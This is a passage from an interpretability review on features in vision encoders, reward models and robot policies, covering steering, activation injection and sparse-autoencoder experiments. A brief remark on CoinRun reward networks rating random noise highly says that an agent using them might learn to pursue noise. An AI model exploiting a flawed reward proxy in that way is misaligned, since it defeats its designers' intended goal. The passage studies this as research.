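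When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the encoder, the unit's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For class-token units, which they steered through combinations of patch units, it did so 87.0% of the time. One of these class-token units depended most on an Elsewhere unit, so DINOv3 seems to have Elsewhere units too. Steering directly along the gradient ruined the picture once the change exceeded about 1% of the size of the patch activations. The pictures also depend on what the decoder learned to generate, and they don't show whether any task uses the unit.

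Steering an encoder connected to a language model comes closer to testing whether the model uses a feature. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing a "chocolate" direction from the DINOv2 patches that showed a cookie changed the description from a girl eating a chocolate cookie to a girl eating a sandwich. Replacing it with a "bread" direction produced "bread". The same method was unreliable with CLIP. Changing selected patches often had no effect, and changing all patches to turn a cat into a dog produced a description of a person in a blue jacket by a fence. Such a result suggests that the change created unnatural activations, so it is weak evidence about how CLIP represents cats.

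### Separate detectors or a common stock?

Classification, segmentation and depth estimation use different units in DINOv2. This result fits a shared set of features better than a separate set of detectors for each task, because DINOv2 wasn't trained on any of these tasks and so training can't have dedicated any unit to estimating depth. Under this interpretation, each readout selects the shared features that are useful for its task.

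The study doesn't show that these features are concepts. A concept has to serve many tasks, and the study found little overlap in the features that different tasks use. But the three tasks require such different information that even a network full of concepts might show little overlap. If the autoencoder splits concepts into fragments, two tasks could also use the same concept through different fragments. The scores come from linear readouts of the last layer, so they show what a simple readout of that layer would use. A language model or a robot may use the same activations quite differently.

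A better test would use several tasks that all need the same category. The table shows hypothetical drops in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing a group of units that respond to dogs.

| Units removed | Naming dogs | Counting dogs | Outlining dogs | Judging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog units that all three dog tasks share | 30 | 28 | 25 | 1 |
| Dog units that only naming uses | 30 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
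| Random units, equally active | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The units in the top row would plausibly represent a concept, while those in the middle row would be specific to one task, even though both respond to the same photographs. The researcher should then retrain the readouts with those units still removed and repeat the measurements. If accuracy recovers, other units in the encoder also carry information about dogs that the original readouts weren't using.

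## Telling object recognition from motor plans in robots and game-playing agents

A robot or game-playing agent responds to what it sees by moving, which makes its features harder to interpret than those of a network that names, counts or outlines objects in a picture. In training, an object, its usual location and the movement that reaches it tend to occur together. If a robot learns from demonstrations in which a mug is always on the left of the table, then "mug", "left side of the table" and "reach to the left" describe the training data equally well.

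Suppose a unit in this robot is strongly active whenever the arm fetches the mug. The table shows the activation each description predicts in three new situations.

| New situation | Mug | Left side of the table | Reach to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug stands on the right, and the arm fetches it | high | low | low |
| A bowl stands in the mug's usual place, and the arm fetches it | low | high | high |
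| The mug is in its usual place, but the arm starts further left and reaches rightwards | high | high | low |

Researchers have mostly made changes like the first two, so their experiments separate objects from places better than they separate places from movements.

### A coin in an unusual position

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level, avoiding enemies and lava, to reach a coin at the end. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks to predict the reward for each step of the game from the frames before and after that step. The reward is 10 if the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. These networks don't play the game, but an agent that used their predictions as its goal would pursue whatever they had learned to associate with reward.

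The two main networks did very well by the usual measure. Their squared errors were 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward. Filan then edited by hand the frames from 16 steps in which the character reached the coin. The correct reward is 10 in every row of the table.

| Frames | Average prediction, first network | Average prediction, second network |
|---|---|---|
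| Unedited | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved to the left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the character, who jumps up to it | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The networks had learned something about the coin. When Filan optimised a pair of frames to raise the predicted reward, the changes began around the character and the coin, even after Filan moved both to one side. The networks' predictions still seemed correct when the coin was removed or replaced with an enemy. But they detected success only when the character and coin were arranged roughly as in training. The edit that changed this arrangement also lifted the coin off the ground and put the character at an unusual height in the frame, so it doesn't show which part of the arrangement mattered.

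Filan also trained probes to read the distance between the character and the coin. For frames with the coin in view, guessing the average gave an error of 1.83. The best probe on the first network reduced this to 0.86, but a probe on the last hidden layer had an error of 1.82. Filan averaged each layer's activations over the whole image before probing, which can hide the positions of two small objects, so the results for earlier layers are hard to interpret. The result for the last layer is more informative, because the network does the same averaging there before it predicts the reward. But the network only has to detect whether the character is touching the coin, and a feature that did this perfectly would carry little information about the distance between them.

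Both networks also predicted high rewards for frames of random coloured noise, with averages between 7 and 71. An agent that relied on them might learn to look at noise instead of collecting coins.

### Cheese and the top-right corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned much the same reward. The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one it follows.

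*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* identifies eleven channels, or maps of activations, that track the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from another maze, the mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, and differently if it was not. In a blog post with the same title, they describe editing a map directly by setting a single activation to +5.5, after which the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. Turner, Mini and colleagues report in *Paper* (2023), a summary of the same work, that changing all the cheese channels worked better than changing one.

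Turner then computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse ignore the cheese, and adding a different vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner. Turner also combined the two edits, with limited but substantial success. So the network had separate representations of two goals, the cheese and the corner, that training had almost always rewarded together.

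The network's representation of the cheese still depended on where cheese usually appeared. Steering with one activation worked reliably only when the target was in the upper right. In most of the further examples in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the mouse went to the top right even when the team copied the cheese channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right. The channels could redirect the mouse within the region where cheese had appeared in training, but often not outside it.

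These experiments also leave open whether the channels represent where the cheese is or where the mouse should go. Both predict the same movements in an agent whose only task is to reach cheese, and the channels may well represent both. A researcher could find out more by retraining the later layers to avoid cheese while keeping the channels fixed. If the mouse quickly learned to stay away from the location the channels encoded, the later layers would be using the channels as information about where the cheese is.

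### Injecting one task into another

Robots offer a better test, because one network can carry out many tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In several of these models, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" uses the result to generate movements. In π0.5, a 3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence, the action expert has 18 layers and produces 50 movements at a time.

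These models do well on standard tests but are fragile. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeds more than 90% of the time in its usual surroundings, but only 8% to 38% of the time when the objects are in slightly different positions. It might be recognising the objects but making small errors in reaching for them, or it might be repeating movements towards their old positions.

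Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to decide between these explanations by transplanting activations from one task to another. For π0.5, the procedure was:

1. Let the robot complete task A, and record the activations of the action expert at every step.
2. Put the robot in the scene for task B and give it the instruction for task B.
3. At every step, replace the activations in layers 16 and 17 with those from the same step of task A.
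4. Compare the robot's movements with its normal movements in each task.

If m is the robot's movement at one step, and m_A and m_B are its normal movements in the two tasks, the comparison is

Δ = cos(m, m_A) − cos(m, m_B).

A positive Δ means the movement points more toward task A. For example, cosines of 0.7 and 0.3 give a Δ of 0.4. The main results leave out near ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. Grant and colleagues ran versions of this experiment on five models.

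| Model | Episodes | Followed task A, near ties left out | Followed task A, near ties included | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the fourth column uses the velocity of the robot's hand and somewhat fewer episodes, so it isn't directly comparable with the third.

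Injection nearly always stopped the robot from doing what it was told, but only π0.5 followed the old task consistently on every measure. The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T are close to what a meaningless disturbance might produce. When Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into π0.5, the movements were closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, because a movement that resembles neither task can still be slightly closer to either one. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two different interventions. Injecting activations into its action expert gave 78.6%, while injecting them into its vision-language part gave 25.6% and usually made the arm stall. GR00T's result varied from 85.6% on one set of tasks to 33.3% on another.

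Grant and colleagues also mixed the recorded activations with π0.5's own. When a quarter of the mixture came from task A, the robot followed that task in 4 of 35 episodes, and its success at task B, the current task, fell from 34 episodes to 19. When half came from task A, the robot followed task A in 34 of 35. So disturbing the current task took a smaller share of injected activations than redirecting the arm did.

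### The arm that grasped at empty air

Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a physical UR10e robot arm. They tested injection on two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected activations from the stacking task while the instruction was to move the toy, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected activations from the toy task while the instruction was to stack the blocks, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task, and with random activations it did so in one of 48 trials.

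Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm still went to the recorded position. It closed its hand on empty air or, if another block was there, picked up that block. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", or movement plans tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The experiment supports a narrower claim. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two layers of π0.5's action expert, so the network has little left to compute after the injection. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into movements, and in simulation, injecting the recorded activations together with the recorded noise reproduced the original movement exactly. Grant and colleagues also reused the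 noise on the physical arm, so the arm was replaying its old movements, much as if they had recorded its motor commands and played them back. Even a robot with an excellent concept of a soft toy would reach for empty air in this experiment, because its last layers would contain the movement it had computed for the toy's old position.

The control with random activations shows that the content of the injected activations matters, but that content could be a stored movement rather than a recognized object.

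The robot's behavior without injection is better evidence about recognition. When Grant and colleagues moved the object and gave π0.5 the matching instruction, the arm reached for the object in its new position, so some earlier part of the system must have used the camera to find it. The simulated robots' failures with moved objects show that this ability is limited, but those failures come from ordinary operation, so the injection was not needed to show this.

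Another result suggests that "program" may not fully describe these activations. Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps before injecting them, so the robot might receive activations from the end of a task at the beginning. In one set of tests on π0.5, the robot still followed the old task in 87% of episodes, compared with 100% when the steps were in their original order. If the activations contained only a sequence of movements, shuffling should have lowered that rate more. They may also contain something that stays the same throughout the task, such as the target's position. Grant and colleagues also point out that the positions could be relative to other things in the scene rather than fixed in the workspace. Moving the whole scene together would show which is true, but they didn't try it.

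### Where the goal enters

Grant and colleagues also intervened in the vision-language part, much further from the motor output. In scenes that offered several possible tasks, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then edited the activations at the filler's positions, using the difference between normal activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. The table gives the number of episodes in which the robot completed the chosen task. "Best edit" means the most successful edit tried on each model.

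| Model | Filler only | Filler with best edit | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The edit restored the goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits from other tasks had little effect. In π0.5, adding one direction in an early layer was enough in 113 of 150 episodes. The rest of the network still has to locate the object and compute the movement, so the edit supplies a goal rather than a finished movement.

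The experiment by Grant and colleagues doesn't show how general the represented goal is. They calculated each edit from the same scene in which they tested it, and the robot already knew how to do the task, so the direction could represent "the wine bottle" or something closer to "the third task in this scene". They also didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

A robot can also have information about its instruction but make little use of it. Linear probes on each model's late layers distinguished kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But the success rates show that in many tasks the robots did not need an instruction.

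| Model | Scene suggests the task: instruction | Scene suggests the task: none | Several tasks possible: instruction | Several tasks possible: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The models depended heavily on the instruction when a scene allowed several tasks. OpenVLA-OFT hardly used the instruction when the scene made the task clear, but SmolVLA never succeeded without one on the tasks in the second and third columns. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

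The probes distinguished between kinds of instruction that included the correct one, an empty one, a negated one and one with the wrong object. A probe could separate many of these by their wording, so high accuracy is limited evidence that the network represents what they mean. There is a real gap between what the probes can read from the network and what the robots use, but the probes don't show that the robots understood the instructions and then disregarded them.

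### Changing the object, the picture or the target position

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) comes closer to separating objects from movements. It applies block-sparse featurizers, which use small subspaces as units, to several robot models. In the steering experiments, one of these models, MolmoAct2, was instructed to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers searched for a small set of features that would send the arm to the other object without changing the camera image or the instruction.

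They did this at three points in the network. In layer 3, they edited the activations for the noun in the instruction, such as "banana". In layer 7, they edited image tokens covering the table. In layer 23, they edited the token from which the model begins to generate its movements. As a reference, they first replaced all the relevant activations at each point with those from a run in which the robot was after the other object. Their score is the share of this effect that the selected features reproduced:

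recovery = 100 × (s · p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is how far the full replacement shifts the end of the predicted movement and s is how far the selected features shift it. If p is 20 centimetres to the left and s is 17 centimetres to the left, recovery is 85%.

The study's most useful feature is that it tested each edit under a different new condition.

| Edited activations | New condition | Recovery with blocks | Recovery with single directions |
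|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | The two objects change places | 83.8% (2.15 blocks) | 81.9% (3.50 directions) |
| Image tokens | The instruction names the other object | 84.6% (20.40 blocks) | 97.3% (36.25 directions) |
| Start of the movement | A different pair of objects | 99.7% (1 block) | 98.2% (1 direction) |

The numbers in brackets are the average number of features in each edit. When the objects change places, the arm has to move in the opposite direction to reach the same one. The noun edit still worked, so those features specify which object to fetch and not which way to move. The image edit changes where each object appears to be. It also worked when a new instruction required the opposite movement, so it doesn't encode a movement either. The last edit adds one fixed vector, and it sent the arm to the same side of the table whatever objects were there, so that vector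 represents a position or a movement and not an object.

The noun edit has the opposite problem from Grant and colleagues' injection. Layer 3 is so close to the input that the edit may do little more than replace one word with another. The edit is good evidence that later layers can turn an object's name into a movement towards wherever the object is, but weaker evidence that layer 3 itself contains a concept of the object.

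The researchers then left the noun edit on for whole episodes. The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a basket, and the positions of the objects and basket varied at random. With about two blocks per edit, the arm went for the substituted object in all 60 trials and completed the task in 93.3% of them. With single directions, the figures were 88.3% and 75.0%. A stored movement couldn't explain this, because the right movement was different each time. The researchers tested the other two edits only on the first stretch of predicted movement, because a fixed edit to the image tokens would soon become wrong as the objects and arm moved.

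One block in layer 3 of π0.5 is active both for words such as names of containers and for camera images of containers. Different containers occupy different parts of its subspace. Another block varies with how far the gripper is open. A third follows the position of the robot's hand in space, although π0.5 receives only the robot's joint angles. The first block looks like a category and the other two are graded, but the researchers didn't test whether later layers use them that way.

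### Features tied to events

Other features are active at particular moments in a task. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for these automatically. Their program first simplifies the path of the robot's hand into a few nearly straight stretches and marks the points where they meet. It then groups these points by what the camera shows, the state of the robot and how far the task has progressed. The groups correspond to events such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object. Finally, the program ranks sparse-autoencoder features by whether their activation rises, falls or peaks at those events.

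To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues zeroed one feature at a time and measured how many percentage points the robot's success rate fell. They compared the features tied to events with random features and with features that were highly active throughout a task.

| Part of the model | Tied to events | Highly active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 19.2 | 4.5 | no drop |
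| π0.5, vision-language part | 0.7 to 2.7 | 0.2 to 2.8 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 81.2 to 96.4 | 96.2 to 96.4 | 0.7 to 23.4 |

In OpenVLA, when a feature was active predicted its importance much better than how strongly it was active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so we can learn little about events there from this experiment. The small drops in performance after removing features from the vision-language part don't show that those features are unimportant, since other features may compensate for them.

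Intervening on the features that Jin and colleagues selected for one task harmed performance on other tasks nearly as much. The researchers suggest that many of these features contribute to movements that several tasks share, such as closing the gripper. Such a feature can be useful in many tasks without representing a concept, because the robot may be making the same movement each time.

The method also favours motor features because it defines events by changes in the path of the hand. If the hand kept moving as before, the method would miss an object slipping from the gripper or a switch to a different object, so recognising such changes would not count in a feature's favour.

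Jin and colleagues found clearer examples of control over movement by strengthening features than by removing them. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on average, and the robot still completed the task in all 20 trials. In another task, strengthening a different feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. That second feature came from the random sample rather than the ranking, so a feature can influence how the arm moves without being tied to an event.

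A feature from the October study is a better example of a detector for one kind of event. The researchers found a block in π0.5 that was active at 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and at none of 25 moments during successful grasps. They used it to find similar moments in the training data, which made up 1.38% of the data, and trained a new model that learned nothing from the movements at those moments. When they closed the gripper before it had grasped anything, the new model took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the original. The new model still completed ordinary tasks in all 20 trials. This shows that the block identifies the examples that teach recovery. The researchers never changed the block while the robot was running, so they didn't test whether activity in the block causes the robot to recover.

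### From concepts to action-guiding detectors

The early features for nouns and goals are the best candidates for concepts. They specify an object or task, and the rest of the network can combine them with different positions and movements. But "pick up the banana" and "pick up the banana and put it in the basket" are too similar to show that a feature can be used in many tasks. If the same edit also changed which object the robot pointed to, avoided or counted, that would be much stronger evidence that the feature represents a concept.

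The features in MolmoAct2's image tokens are harder to classify. They seem to describe where things are, while the instruction determines how the robot responds. A simple detector that meant both "object on the left" and "reach left" wouldn't allow the response to change with the instruction, so these features aren't tied to one action. But the edits replaced the contents of a whole region of the image, so they don't show whether individual features represent kinds of object, positions or both.

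The evidence favours the view that features near the motor output guide action. The position vector in MolmoAct2 works for any pair of objects, and the last layers of π0.5's action expert can reproduce a movement after its target has gone. But not all of these features are detectors. The feature that sets how high the arm lifts a bowl adjusts a movement already under way, and nobody has shown that it responds to anything particular in the scene. If later experiments confirm its effect on the robot, the block for failed grasps is a better example of an action-guiding detector, because it responds to a situation that calls for one kind of action.

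These stages come from different models, so nobody has yet traced the whole sequence in one robot. A good start would be to repeat Grant and colleagues' moved-toy test at a series of earlier points in π0.5. If the injected activations carry only the goal and leave the current camera information in place, the arm should go to the toy's new position. If they already contain a target position, the arm should go to the old one. The layer at which the arm's destination changes would show where the network converts the target object into a position to reach for. Starting the arm from a different place would then show whether the later layers store that position or only the movement that reached it from the original starting point.
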